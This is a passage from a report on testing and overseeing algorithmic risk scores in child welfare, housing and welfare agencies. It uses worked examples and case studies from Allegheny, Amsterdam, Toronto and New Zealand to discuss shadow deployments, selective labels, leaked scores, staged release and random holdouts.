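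An agency can easily give caseworkers the authority to override a tool by writing a rule or adding a button, but giving them the means to use that authority costs money. In Poland, counsellors had the authority but very little time. Dutch reviewers lacked information about the score, and more time with the file would not have told them that the score depended on nationality. At the Home Office, if Privacy International is right, officials can reject a recommendation, but doing so takes extra work.

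Competence is harder to judge. The EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), from the body that supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, includes the operator's expertise among its requirements. A caseworker who uses a risk score needs, at least, to know her own field well enough to recognise when a family or claimant does not fit the usual pattern, and to know what the score predicts and from which records. Many experienced screeners in the Colorado and Allegheny studies knew their field this well but only guessed at how the score worked.

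These requirements also depend on one another. An explanation of a score is useless to someone with no time to read it, and a skilled caseworker with enough time can still be afraid to use her authority if managers treat every override as a fault. To show that its review is meaningful, an agency would therefore have to examine how staff work as well as their job descriptions.

Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws neglect the quality of oversight and the place of human overseers in an organisation's governance. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. Such policies may then do harm, because an agency can use a human reviewer to justify a faulty tool and blame that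 reviewer when the tool fails.

The objection is strongest where reviewers see only a recommendation and have no independent knowledge of the case. It is weaker for a screener who has just spoken to the caller. Allegheny staff, for example, investigated many families whose scores were too low because of a software fault. Green's proposed remedy allows for this difference. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its staff can oversee it as intended.

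## How a shadow deployment works and what it measures

Green would require agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that their staff can oversee it. An agency can collect part of that evidence before any caseworker sees a score by running the model in the background on live cases, a method software engineers already use.

*Shadow mode deployments*, a blog post by nlathia, describes software that flagged cases where customers should get an automatic answer. The team had trained it on old conversations with unreliable labels and did not want to risk sending customers bad answers. In shadow mode, the software flagged cases but sent customers nothing, and colleagues checked a sample by hand. Within days the team knew the software's *precision* (the share of flagged cases that deserved a flag) and *recall* (the share of deserving cases that it flagged).

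SE-ML's engineering guide *Enable Shadow Deployment* recommends shadow deployment for catching differences between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. In the guide, an older model continues to make the decisions while the new one runs alongside it. In casework, staff make the decisions instead of an older model.

### The procedure

Suppose a child protection agency wants to try a new model on its hotline. It first fixes the model version and the *action threshold*, the score at which the model would recommend an investigation. If the developers change the model halfway through, the results will mix two models, and if the agency chooses the threshold afterwards, it can pick whichever one happens to give the best results.

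The software scores each referral when staff would have seen the score, using only the data available then. It stores the score with the time and a copy of the inputs. An analyst who scored all the referrals at the end of the month would include records that arrived after staff made their decisions.

Nobody who can affect the case may see the tool's output. This rules out the screener, the supervisor, the investigator and the manager who assigns referrals. Staff work as usual, and the agency logs what they decide and when.

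The agency also has to follow what happens to the families, including those whose reports staff closed. If the model predicts removal from home within two years, the agency will not have full results until two years after the last referral. Expert review is faster. Experienced screeners from another office read a sample of files, containing only what staff knew at the time, and judge whether each report should have been investigated. They do not see the score or the original decision. If two screeners read each file separately, the agency can also measure how often they disagree.

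These reviewers judge the current report, while the model forecasts removal from home. The agency therefore needs outcomes to test the forecast and the reviewers' judgments to test the recommendation to investigate.

Finally, the agency applies a launch rule written before the run. The rule might allow a launch only if reviewers confirmed at least 60 per cent of the flags and the model flagged no more families than investigators can visit. It might also limit how much more often the model wrongly flags one group than another. Without such a rule, managers who have paid for a model can usually find some measure on which it did well. The rule should also name a simple alternative the model must beat, such as ranking families by their number of earlier reports.

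### Faults that tests on old records miss

Developers normally test a model on old records, which can contain information that nobody had when the decision was due. Engineers call this *data leakage*. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey et al., 2024) describes an example from a model built in Allegheny County to predict which tenants facing eviction would become homeless. One strong predictor was whether the database held a tenant's real age or only an estimate. The county's system overwrote this entry whenever the tenant dealt with a service that recorded ages. A real age could therefore mean that the tenant had gone to a social service after the supposed prediction date, and that the model was using this later contact to predict homelessness.

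A shadow run prevents this kind of leakage, because the later entry does not yet exist when the software computes the score. It can also reveal faults in the live system, such as the one that produced wrong scores in Allegheny's child welfare tool. In a shadow run, an analyst could have recalculated each family's score weekly and investigated any large jump, such as from 4 to 14. New records would explain some of the jumps, but the fault affected so many scores that a routine check would probably have found it before screeners saw any of the wrong scores.

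The run also measures how many live cases the threshold flags. A threshold that flagged a fifth of the old records may flag a third of the live cases if the mix of cases differs, and the agency may not have enough investigators to visit them all.

### Baseline agreement and what changes when staff see the score

Suppose the hotline's model scores 1,000 referrals in shadow mode and flags 200 for investigation. Blind reviewers judge 140 of the flags correct and 60 wrong. Staff who have not seen the scores investigate 100 of the 140 correctly flagged referrals and 20 of the 60 wrongly flagged ones.

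baseline agreement on flagged referrals = (100 + 20) ÷ 200 = 60 per cent

The agency then shows the score on a comparable set of 1,000 referrals. Ideally, both sets come from the same months and the software chooses at random which referrals display the score, as in the Larimer trial. For simplicity, suppose this set also has 140 correct flags and 60 wrong ones. Staff now investigate 115 of the correctly flagged referrals and 35 of the wrongly flagged ones.

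agreement with the score visible = (115 + 35) ÷ 200 = 75 per cent

Staff have investigated 30 more flagged referrals than before. Fifteen of those investigations were useful and 15 were commission errors, because the reviewers, using the same files as staff, found grounds for closing those reports. A manager who saw only that agreement had risen from 60 to 75 per cent could not tell how many of the extra investigations were errors.

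Among referrals they would otherwise have closed, staff appear to have followed wrong flags as often as correct ones. Without the score, they would have closed 40 referrals of each kind. The tool changed 15 of those 40 decisions in each group, assuming it did not lead staff to close any referrals they would have investigated. The investigation rate rose by 25 percentage points for wrong flags (from 33 to 58 per cent) and by only 11 for correct ones (from 71 to 82) because there were fewer wrong flags, so 15 decisions made up a larger share of them. Persuading staff to trust the tool more would add useful and useless investigations in equal numbers, so they would do better to learn which flags to doubt.

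With groups this small, chance could explain much of the difference. The 95 per cent interval is about 5 to 25 for the 15 extra wrong investigations and about 1 to 29 for the 15 useful ones. An agency would need several times as many referrals to find out whether staff could tell good flags from bad.

So far the example covers only the 200 flagged referrals, and omission errors occur among the other 800. Suppose reviewers judge that 60 of these also needed an investigation. The full results might then look like this:

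| Model's output | Reviewers' judgement | Referrals | Investigated, score hidden | Investigated, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Investigate | 140 | 100 | 115 |
| Flagged | Close | 60 | 20 | 35 |
| Not flagged | Investigate | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Not flagged | Close | 740 | 74 | 44 |

When staff could see that the model had not flagged a referral, they missed ten more cases that needed a visit (omission errors), but they also spared 30 families an unnecessary investigation. Over all 1,000 referrals, missed cases fell from 60 to 55 and unnecessary investigations from 94 to 79, even though the tool caused ten omission errors and 15 commission errors. The agency would still have to ask how serious the ten new misses were, because one child left in grave danger may matter more than many avoided visits.

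Agreement across all the referrals is higher, at 81 per cent with the score hidden and 88 per cent with it shown, because staff investigate only a minority of reports and the model flags only a minority. Even if staff had chosen their 234 investigations at random, they would have agreed with the model about 66 per cent of the time. An agency should therefore report agreement separately for flagged and unflagged cases.

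A shadow run fills in only the column for hidden scores, but that column shows where staff and the model differ. Staff found 140 of the 200 referrals that needed an investigation. The model also flagged 140, including 40 that staff missed, but it missed 40 that staff found. The score therefore contains information that would help staff if they applied it to the 40 referrals they missed.

### Outcomes that depend on the decision

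The example relies on reviewers who read files from every group. Many agencies would be tempted to save that expense by using the results of their own investigations instead. In the shadow run, investigators visited 120 of the 200 flagged families. If their findings match the reviewers' judgements, they confirmed a problem in 100. Based on those visits alone, the model would appear right 83 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 70 per cent.

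This is the selective labels problem. Staff chose the 120 families because something in the file or the call worried them, so the visited families were in more trouble than the 80 whose reports staff closed. The closed reports include 40 of the 60 wrong flags, but the agency doesn't learn that these flags were wrong because nobody visits those families. Its records also wouldn't show that 20 unflagged cases needed a visit, because staff missed them too.

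A longer run does not help, because the same kinds of families would still be missing from the records. The agency has to obtain a judgement on some of the cases that staff closed. It could have reviewers read all 200 flagged files and a random 100 of the unflagged ones, and count each unflagged file eight times. If 7.5 per cent of unflagged referrals need an investigation, the sample should contain about seven or eight of them, and the estimate for all unflagged referrals could be anywhere from about 20 to 100. Reading more of the files just below the threshold, and giving each a smaller weight to match, should narrow that range if most of the model's misses are there.

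If the whole profession takes one kind of neglect too lightly, reviewers will share that blind spot and mark the model wrong whenever it flags such a family and the screener closes the report. This makes it worth tracking outcomes that other institutions record, such as hospital visits, even though they arrive late.

Those outcomes do not fully solve the problem either, because help can prevent the event that the model predicted. *Do homelessness prevention programs prevent homelessness?* (Phillips and Sullivan, 2023) reports a randomised trial that offered people at imminent risk of losing their homes financial help averaging nearly $2,000. The help reduced homelessness by 3.8 percentage points from a base rate of 4.1 per cent. If staff give such help during a shadow run and it prevents a tenant from becoming homeless, a correct prediction counts as a false alarm.

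### Leaked scores

The baseline is reliable only if staff don't see the scores. Suppose they learn the score in 40 of the 200 flagged cases, perhaps because someone left it visible on a manager's dashboard, and respond to it as they would after launch. Agreement will be 75 per cent in those cases and 60 per cent in the other 160, giving a measured baseline of 63 per cent. The agency will later conclude that showing the score raised agreement by 12 percentage points, when the true increase was 15. The error will be harder to correct if staff look up scores mainly for the families that worry them.

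Screeners can learn about scores without seeing them. If a manager uses the scores to decide which reports staff read first, a screener may guess that the first reports are the high-risk ones. An analyst who sees a score of 20 on a closed report may feel obliged to warn the supervisor, and there are ethical arguments for doing so. The agency should record each warning and analyse those cases separately.

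The hotline can limit leaks by storing scores in a separate system and logging everyone who opens it. It can also test for leaks by asking screeners to guess whether the model flagged the referral in a sample of cases. Experienced staff will do better than chance, since they know that long histories tend to produce high scores. But if guesses suddenly improve in one team or one week, someone has probably seen the scores.

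The model's output can also leak into the expert review. If the agency sends reviewers only flagged files, they know before opening each file that the model flagged it, and may look harder for something wrong. Mixing in unflagged files prevents this.

### Allegheny's list of 100 tenants

Vajiac and colleagues ran their homelessness model in shadow mode. Under Allegheny County's existing process, tenants with an eviction notice phone a helpline or reach the programme through another organisation, then join a waiting list. A social worker considers them in order of arrival. Many are evicted before their turn, and tenants who never ask for help don't receive any. The model instead assesses everyone with a recent eviction case who is not already homeless, and lists the 100 most likely to use homelessness services, such as a shelter, within 12 months. The researchers chose 100 because the county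 can help about that many people a month.

The researchers produced the list as of 1 September 2022, using all the data available by then, while the county went on distributing money as before. By the end of August 2023, 22 of the 100 people on the list had used homelessness services (the 95 per cent interval, by this report's calculation, is about 15 to 31). Among all tenants facing eviction, only about 2 per cent use such services within a year. The result was close to the 20 per cent the researchers had found in tests on older records, which suggests that leakage had not seriously inflated the earlier results.

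Twelve of the 100 received rental assistance, and four of those 12 still used homelessness services. Another 17 used the services but had neither asked for nor received assistance. Vajiac and colleagues count these 17 as people whom the model would have reached and the existing process missed. Some might still not have benefited, because the researchers left the programme's eligibility rules out of the model and the county would have had to find each person and offer the money in time.

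Assistance can hide what would have happened without it, as with the eight people who received it and did not use homelessness services. The model was correct for 30 people if the money kept all eight from homelessness, but for only 22 if it made no difference. The run cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

A simple rule might have done nearly as well. On the older records, ranking tenants by how recently they had been homeless was right about 15 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for the best models. The rule found 23 per cent of the people the existing process overlooked, and the model found 28 per cent. The published results of the shadow run compare the model only with the waiting list, so they do not show whether it also outperformed the rule on live data.

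The model was also much better at predicting homelessness among people who had been homeless before. In the earlier tests, it identified 55 per cent of those who became homeless again but only 4 per cent of those who became homeless for the first time. The waiting list mostly serves people with no history of homelessness, who made up over 80 per cent of recipients in one group the researchers examined. Replacing the list with the model would therefore have shifted money towards tenants who had been homeless before, as well as towards those at higher risk.

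The run tested prediction and targeting. It did not test reliance, because no social worker saw the model's list. The existing process also did not require anyone to judge tenants who did not apply, so the overlap of 12 people is not a baseline agreement rate in the sense used for the hotline. The overlap reflects who phoned, who was eligible and who reached the front of the queue, as well as any judgement by staff.

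### The trial that followed

Vajiac and colleagues planned a randomised trial to measure what the shadow run could not. They would compare people selected by the model with people selected by the existing process, and give some people in each group no assistance. Homelessness rates among those without assistance would show which method found people at greater risk. Comparing people with and without assistance would show whether the money helped. They recognised that the trial would mean refusing eligible applicants who would otherwise have been paid.

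The county chose a less drastic version. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, a dissertation by one of the model's developers, reports that the system was live and producing weekly lists of about 30 people. The county still serves people who apply, and it uses the lists to reach others. For instance, if a family already has a child welfare caseworker, that caseworker tells them about the money. The trial began in early 2025 and was still under way when Baumann wrote, so the dissertation gives no result.

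In Data-Smart City Solutions' *Data-Driven Models for Eviction Prevention*, the county's chief analytics officer cites as an early sign of success that many people who received assistance are still housed. Without a comparison group, this is weak evidence, because most recipients could be expected to stay out of shelters anyway. In the shadow run, 78 of the 100 people listed did not use homelessness services within the year, and 70 of those 78 had received no rental assistance. Some may have been sleeping in cars or on friends' sofas, which the county's records would not show.

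The department's director says in the same article that financial aid can often keep families with children from becoming homeless, while people at the highest risk may need other support. Phillips and Sullivan found larger effects among people with a history of homelessness and among those without children. Both could be right, because families may usually stay housed after receiving money only because most would have done so anyway, while the money may prevent more homelessness among single people even though they lose their homes more often than families do. A model can therefore predict homelessness accurately and still not identify the people whom money would help most.

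### Why Amsterdam's pilot does not qualify

Part of Amsterdam's testing of Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, resembled a shadow run. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a "pre-pilot" in which the city ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants.

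This protected the applicants, but it differed from a shadow deployment in two ways. The city scored the applications retrospectively, so the test could not show how the model would handle data as they arrived. The review was also probably not blind, because reviewers who receive flagged applications to check know what the model concluded about them.

Amsterdam measured how its caseworkers performed without the model. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) calls this an important benchmark that organisations rarely set before deploying such systems. The model was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality, while caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Testing only the model would have revealed its bias but not the different bias in the existing process. The developers then reweighted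 the training data until the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally often.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the revised model. Accounts of this pilot conflict. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. According to the Pulitzer Center article, which came from the same joint investigation, a human reviewed each application at the same time.

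Under either version, the pilot was not a shadow deployment, because the model's output affected what happened to applicants. According to *Researchworthiness*, the official Algorithm Register entry, flagged applications went to enforcement staff, who checked whether an investigation was justified. The rest went to income support staff, who could still refer them to enforcement. The "human review" in the Pulitzer Center account may have been this check by enforcement staff, who already knew that the model had flagged the application. The entry mentions training and work instructions to prevent automation bias, but does not include any measurement of whether they worked.

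In the pilot, the model flagged more applications than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding those that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. The city stopped the project in November 2023.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. The training data came entirely from past investigations, so more than half the cases in it had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. This is a consequence of selective labels, and a true shadow run could have caught part of the problem early. If the city had hidden the model's output and left the decisions to caseworkers, it would have seen within weeks that the model was flagging too many applications, without sending any of those applicants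 to enforcement. Discovering the reversed bias would have taken longer, because someone would have had to establish which flags were wrong.

### Silent trials in hospitals

Medical researchers call the same method a silent trial. *The silent trial*, a 2022 paper by Jethro Kwong and colleagues, describes one at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. Their model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. It had an AUC of 0.90 in development, but when the researchers ran it on new patients without showing doctors the results, the AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. They found that the new cases differed from the development data in patient age, the side of the affected kidney and image format. After they corrected for this, the AUC in two further sets of patients was between 0.85 and 0.91.

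The model in that trial worked on the developers' records but failed on the next patients, and an agency should look for the same fault in casework. Hospitals can check such predictions more easily than a hotline can, because later scans or surgery often show whether a kidney was obstructed. But treatment can hide outcomes in medicine too. If a doctor suspects an infection and gives antibiotics early, a patient whom a silent model correctly flagged for sepsis may never develop it.

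Hospitals and social agencies also share a reason to run their own trials. Liu and colleagues point out that buyers cannot rely on a vendor's reported accuracy, because developers usually build a model for a different population or setting from the buyer's. In child welfare, a score of 20 meant a higher chance of removal in Larimer County than in Douglas County, so a threshold that suited one county could send investigators to too many or too few families in the other.

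## From hidden to visible scores: limits of shadow deployment and added safeguards

A successful shadow run shows that a model works on an agency's own cases, but it cannot show what staff will do when they see the score. In the hotline example, 200 of the 1,000 referrals needed an investigation, and staff working without the score missed 60 of them. The model flagged 40 of those 60. After launch, the same shadow results could be followed by fewer misses or more. If staff investigate the 40 and otherwise decide as before, they will miss only 20. If they ignore the flags but close every referral without one, they will miss 100, which includes the same 40 and the 60 referrals that needed an investigation but were not flagged.

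### What changes once staff can see the score

During a shadow run the score is hidden, so a screener who wants to know a family's history has to open the file. Once she can see a score that summarises that history, she may skip the file, or she may spend the time she saves on what the caller has just described. Grimon and Mills thought screeners in Larimer County had used the time to focus on the caller's account, but a shadow run there could not have predicted this.

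The caseworker's incentives also change when the score becomes visible. Once it is on file, others can ask her why she closed a report that scored 19. Some Allegheny staff followed scores they doubted because they feared appearing not to use the tool. The agency may also have introduced a default decision, a requirement to give written reasons for overrides, or a monthly meeting to discuss them. Staff may behave differently under different rules, so an agency should settle these before it first tests the visible score.

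An accurate forecast can still lead to worse decisions. A comment published by the Science Media Centre describes a scenario from cancer care. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die soon, so doctors spare them radiotherapy and give it to patients with slow-growing tumours. But the treatment works well on fast-growing tumours and does nothing for slow ones. The untreated patients die early, as predicted, so the model still looks accurate. A housing office could make a similar mistake if it refused rent money to tenants whom a model rated as likely to lose their homes anyway.

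Skill changes more slowly. Piecing together a family's past from old files takes practice, and a screener who relies on the score instead gets less of it, while new recruits may never learn how. Veale (2019), in *Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project*, suggested that staff might disagree with the county's screening tool less often as the office filled with people who had never worked without it. That was a prediction, and fewer disagreements would not prove a loss of skill, because newer staff might have learned when the tool is right. Cheng and Chouldechova's comparison of junior and senior screeners leaves the same doubt.

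An agency could measure skill directly by giving each screener a few past files every year with no score attached and comparing their answers with those of expert reviewers. The tests would need to start before the launch, while everyone still works unaided. A shadow run is a convenient time for them because the agency is already paying for expert reviews.

### A baseline that ages

Suppose staff agreed with the model on 60 per cent of flagged referrals during the shadow run, and on 75 per cent three years after the launch. The tool's effect could be larger or smaller than this 15-point rise, because other things changed in those three years. A third of the screeners left, all staff were trained to give more weight to family history, and a new law changed which cases teachers must report. The tool adds five points if today's staff would agree with the model 70 per cent of the time without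 seeing its score, and 25 points if they would agree 50 per cent of the time.

The model can also become less accurate on new cases because of *concept drift*, a change in the relationship between the records and the outcome. Veale gives demographic, economic and legal changes as possible causes, and adds that some people may become harder to collect data on. Software can detect some kinds of drift, but he also recommends regularly asking front-line workers what has changed. A screener may notice within a week that a hospital has begun reporting a new kind of case, while the change may take months to appear in the statistics.

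Once staff see scores every day, an agency cannot refresh its baseline by repeating the shadow run. It can sensibly test a new version of the model for accuracy by running it silently behind the old one, but staff decisions will already reflect the old score. If the two versions give similar scores, staff will seem to agree independently with the new one, even though they have seen the old one's scores.

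### The New Zealand study of newborns

In a shadow run, an agency withholds a possible warning about a child. New Zealand's government had to decide whether this was acceptable after officials proposed to score every baby born in 2015, about 60,000 children, and follow them for two years.

The government had announced in 2012 that it would explore predictive modelling to find children at risk of abuse, and had commissioned a model from Rhema Vaithianathan's team, then at the University of Auckland. Officials at the Ministry of Social Development wanted to test the model on new cases. According to McLean's *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*, a newspaper report on the released documents, researchers planned to score newborns using maternity, benefit and child protection records, link new records every week or fortnight, and check after two years how many high-scoring children had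 come to the authorities' attention.

According to the Ministry of Social Development's question-and-answer document *Predictive Modelling*, officials wanted to know whether the software would work under nearly live conditions and whether predictions that had held in old records would hold for new children. They also wanted to know whether health services were already identifying the same infants, in which case the model would add little. An independent safety board could have required intervention where a child's risk was very high.

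Anne Tolley, who had just become minister for social development, received the briefing in November 2014. She wrote on it "Not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats" and ordered the work to stop. The ministry withdrew its ethics committee application before the committee considered it. The public learned of this only in July 2015.

*Governing by Algorithm?* (Bukowitz and O’Loughlin, 2022), a teaching case based partly on interviews with Tolley, reports that she objected in part because she understood the ministry to be proposing to withhold services from high-risk children for two years. The ministry had not intended this, but others read the plan the same way. Jacinda Ardern, then the opposition's spokesperson for children, described it in *Bennett’s legacy a test for Tolley* (2015) as leaving high-risk newborns without intervention to see whether the predictions came true.

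That charge has a good answer. According to the Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling*, the police and the child protection agency would have kept acting on every notification, and all children would have received the usual support. Tim Dare, the philosopher who had reviewed the model's ethics for the ministry, wrote in a newspaper article that the children would have received "exactly the same services" as if there had been no study.

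This answer does not address the other part of the objection. According to the ministry's summary, Tolley was concerned about producing scores in real time and then doing nothing beyond the ordinary services. RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015) reports that the briefing also included a warning that information about a child at very high risk might sit in the system without anyone asking for it or acting on it. Vaithianathan, who had developed the model, shared the concern. She expected some of the children to come to harm and did not know how officials would explain that they had known of the risk since birth.

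Vaithianathan also doubted that researchers would learn anything from the study that they had not learned from past records. The ministry had the better argument here. The Toronto kidney model performed well on old patients but did no better than guessing on its first new ones, and nobody could have learned that from the old data.

A further argument for the study is that the scores were weak grounds for action. The ministry estimated that four in ten of the highest-scoring 5 per cent of newborns would have a confirmed finding of maltreatment by the age of ten. Among 60,000 births, that would be about 1,200 of 3,000 children, leaving 1,800 families with no such finding. Officials had also advised against using the model to refer newborns for help yet, because the services were new, might not have room and had unknown benefits. It is hard to see a duty to act on 3,000 scores when nobody knows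 whether the available help works. But the same facts made it less urgent to find out how accurate the scores were. Nevil Pierse, a statistician whom the ministry had asked for a critical review, called the project largely an "excuse for inaction" on poverty and the other causes of abuse.

The ministry turned to a test on about 20 past, anonymised cases, of which it expected to use eight for training and eight for the test. One group of intake social workers would decide the cases without a score. The other would receive the scores and training in how to use them, and an expert panel would judge both groups' decisions. Because the cases were in the past, the test could not harm any child. But only one group would receive training, so a difference between the groups could come from the training, the scores or both. Eight cases would also be too few to include many kinds of model error.

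For any later live use, officials proposed an "ask and answer" system, in which the software would compute a score only after someone had reported a child and a social worker had asked for the score. Every score would then have a reader, so no warnings would go unread, but a shadow run would also be impossible.

### When a hidden score calls for action

Hiding scores is easier to justify at a hotline than it was for the New Zealand ministry, because a trained screener is already considering a report about each child the model scores. The family gets the same attention it would have received before the model was introduced. Most of the New Zealand newborns would have had nobody looking at them, which strengthens the case for acting on a warning. However, a forecast made at birth is weaker evidence of present danger than a teacher's report.

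A high score alone seldom shows that a child needs help today. In Larimer County, even a score of 20 meant about a 50% chance of removal within two years. But a fact discovered while checking a score can require action. For example, an analyst checking a hidden 20 might find that the mother has a second file under another name, with an earlier finding of serious injury, and that staff closed the report without seeing that file. Any official who came across it would have to tell the supervisor, and the research plan does not remove that duty.

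Expert review creates a similar duty. In the hotline example, staff closed 80 of the 200 flagged referrals, and experienced screeners who read the files judged that 40 of these needed an investigation. The agency then has expert judgments about particular families as well as computed scores, so it should have a way to return such files to a supervisor within days, rather than saving them for a report at the end of the run.

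Studies that follow children often have a procedure for responding when a family seems to be at risk. Susan Morton, who led a study of 7,000 New Zealand children from before birth, told RNZ that her team had safeguards to make sure key services were involved in such cases, and had used them. An agency could similarly let one experienced person, who makes no ordinary screening decisions, see the most extreme scores and read those files.

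The timing of such an emergency rule determines how much it disturbs the measurement. Suppose ten of the 200 flagged referrals have extreme scores, and staff alone would have investigated six of them. If the emergency reader sends all ten for investigation before staff decide, measured baseline agreement rises from 60 to 62 per cent. If she sees the scores only after staff have recorded their decision, it stays at 60. The delay should last only hours, and the usual legal rules for urgent reports would apply throughout.

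The rule will still affect the outcomes, since a visit that prevents harm makes a correct prediction look like a false alarm. The agency should mark these cases and report results both with and without them. The agency also learns from the visits what was happening in a few homes that investigators would otherwise never have seen.

### Staged release

When the agency first shows the score to caseworkers, it can start with one team or a small share of cases, so that a mistake affects fewer families. It can then expand only if the results meet conditions it wrote down beforehand. If the agency randomly chooses which teams go first, it can also compare them with the teams still waiting.

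The Department for Education's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024), written for English councils that build such tools for children's social care, separates testing, preparation for deployment, and deployment with monitoring. It recommends these stages but isn't evidence that they prevent harm. Amsterdam's welfare pilot shows a benefit of working in stages, because the city found the reversed bias and could abandon its model after nearly 1,600 applications rather than after full deployment.

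Launching in stages takes time, and for months staff in the same building work under different rules. Haim and Vaithianathan found that the effects of showing a score were strongest in the first months and then faded, so an agency that approved a full launch after eight weeks might be relying on a reaction that will not last. A stage should be long enough for the novelty to wear off. A small stage can also miss rare failures, since a team that sees 40 flagged referrals in a month may not encounter a case in which a wrong score has serious consequences.

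### Recording a judgement before the score appears

In a decide-first display, staff can enter a provisional decision before the software reveals the score. Unlike a shadow run, this lets the agency see which decisions changed once the score appeared and ask reviewers whether each change was an improvement.

Allegheny makes more than 80 screening decisions a day, so spending two extra minutes on each to record a first judgement would take nearly three hours of staff time daily. Busy staff may also enter the first thing that comes to mind, knowing that they can revise it. The software could require them to name the main fact behind their first judgement, but this would take even longer.

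The evidence from casework comes mainly from Douglas County's recorded meetings, where high scores changed only two decisions. Deciding before seeing the score may have kept teams from deferring to it, or made them too reluctant to change their minds. Laboratory tests of a required first judgement point to both possibilities. An agency could learn more by randomly assigning referrals so that teams see the score either immediately or only after making an initial decision, then having reviewers judge the final decisions without knowing when the score was shown.

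Knowing that a score is about to appear may also affect a screener's first judgement. The screener may think less hard, or may guess the score and adjust to it. The agency can test for this by comparing first judgements with decisions on similar cases in which no score ever appears.

### Random holdouts

In a holdout, the software keeps hiding the score in a random share of cases after the launch. This replaces the ageing baseline with a current one. If staff now investigate 75 per cent of flagged referrals when they see the score and 70 per cent when they do not, seeing the score accounts for about five percentage points, whatever the figure was three years ago. The Larimer trial worked similarly, but a small holdout can continue for as long as the agency uses the tool.

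The number of cases depends on the size of the change the agency wants to detect. Suppose it expects the score to raise agreement on flagged cases from a proportion *p*₁ to a proportion *p*₂, and splits those cases equally between a group with the score hidden and a group with it shown. Each group is called an *arm*. The usual approximate formula is

cases per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

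The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. If there were no real difference, the test would still find one, in either direction, in one trial out of 20. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, so the trial would detect a real change of the expected size four times out of five.

For a rise from 60 to 75 per cent, the bracket is 0.24 + 0.1875 = 0.4275 and the squared difference is 0.0225, which gives about 150 flagged cases per arm. A rise from 60 to 65 per cent requires about 1,470 per arm. The second rise is a third the size of the first, but detecting it takes nearly ten times as many cases because the formula squares the difference.

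A permanent holdout would probably hide the score in fewer than half of cases. With unequal groups, more families are needed in total for the same precision, even though fewer are in the hidden group.

| Rise in agreement | Equal arms: total flagged cases | One in ten hidden: total flagged cases | One in ten hidden: cases without a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 75 per cent | 300 | 910 | 91 |
| 60 to 65 per cent | 2,940 | 8,330 | 833 |

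Allegheny had about 11,750 discretionary referrals in 2017. If a model flagged a fifth of them, a one-in-ten holdout could detect the larger rise in about five months but would need three and a half years to detect the smaller one, and a small county might never detect it.

These figures assume that decisions are independent, but decisions by the same team resemble one another, so another decision from the same team adds less information than one from a new team. If the agency shows or hides the score for whole teams, it has to multiply the sample size by the design effect described for the Douglas trial. With 50 flagged cases per team and an illustrative within-team correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The 150 cases per arm become about 520, which requires 11 teams per arm. The 1,470 become about 5,070, which requires 102 teams per arm, or 204 across both arms,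 more than most agencies have.

Assigning the score case by case within each team avoids most of this loss, because every team then contributes to both arms and its general caution cancels out. Some loss remains if teams respond differently to the score. Reports about the same family are also not independent, so the software should keep each family in one arm, as it was meant to in Larimer.

An agency also needs to know how much of a change in agreement comes from commission errors and how much from useful investigations. In the hotline example, showing the score raised investigations of wrongly flagged referrals from 20 to 35 out of 60, and of correctly flagged ones from 100 to 115 out of 140. By the same formula, detecting the rise in commission errors would take about 200 flagged referrals per arm, and detecting the rise in useful investigations would take about 340. Reviewers would have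 to read all of those files to determine which referrals were wrongly flagged.

How serious the ethical concerns about a holdout are depends on what it withholds. A screener who cannot see the score still has the caller's account and the whole file. Allegheny's plan for a separate programme, which Veale reviewed, would have withheld more. Each year, it would have offered extra help to 240 high-scoring families with newborns and denied the offer to another 110 so that researchers could compare the two groups. Veale suggested using families at hospitals outside the programme for comparison instead, or letting health workers reassess families in the control group and offer help to those who needed it.

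He noted that reassessment might force the researchers to recalculate the sample, and an emergency rule in a holdout might do the same. If staff see the score in 10 per cent of the hidden cases and respond as usual, the measured rise shrinks from 15 points to 13.5, and the trial needs about 183 flagged cases per arm instead of 150. Being able to act in an emergency is worth this modest increase. If the evidence clearly shows that children do better when staff see the score, the agency should shrink or end the holdout, and it should decide in advance what evidence would be enough.

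A holdout, like the Larimer trial, cannot show how an office without the tool would perform, because the same staff see scores in their other cases. If reviewers find that decisions on cases with hidden scores have become worse since the original shadow run, staff may have lost skill or the cases may have become harder. The yearly test on past files can help distinguish between these explanations, as long as the files are equally difficult each year.

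### Reviewing agreements as well as overrides

Managers tend to review overrides because the software lists them, but that list leaves out errors in which staff followed the tool. In the hotline example with the score visible, staff departed from the model on 124 referrals and agreed with it on 876. Reviewers who checked all 1,000 referrals would find 69 mistakes among the overrides and 65 among the agreements. Those who read only the overrides would miss almost half the mistakes, including every commission and omission error.

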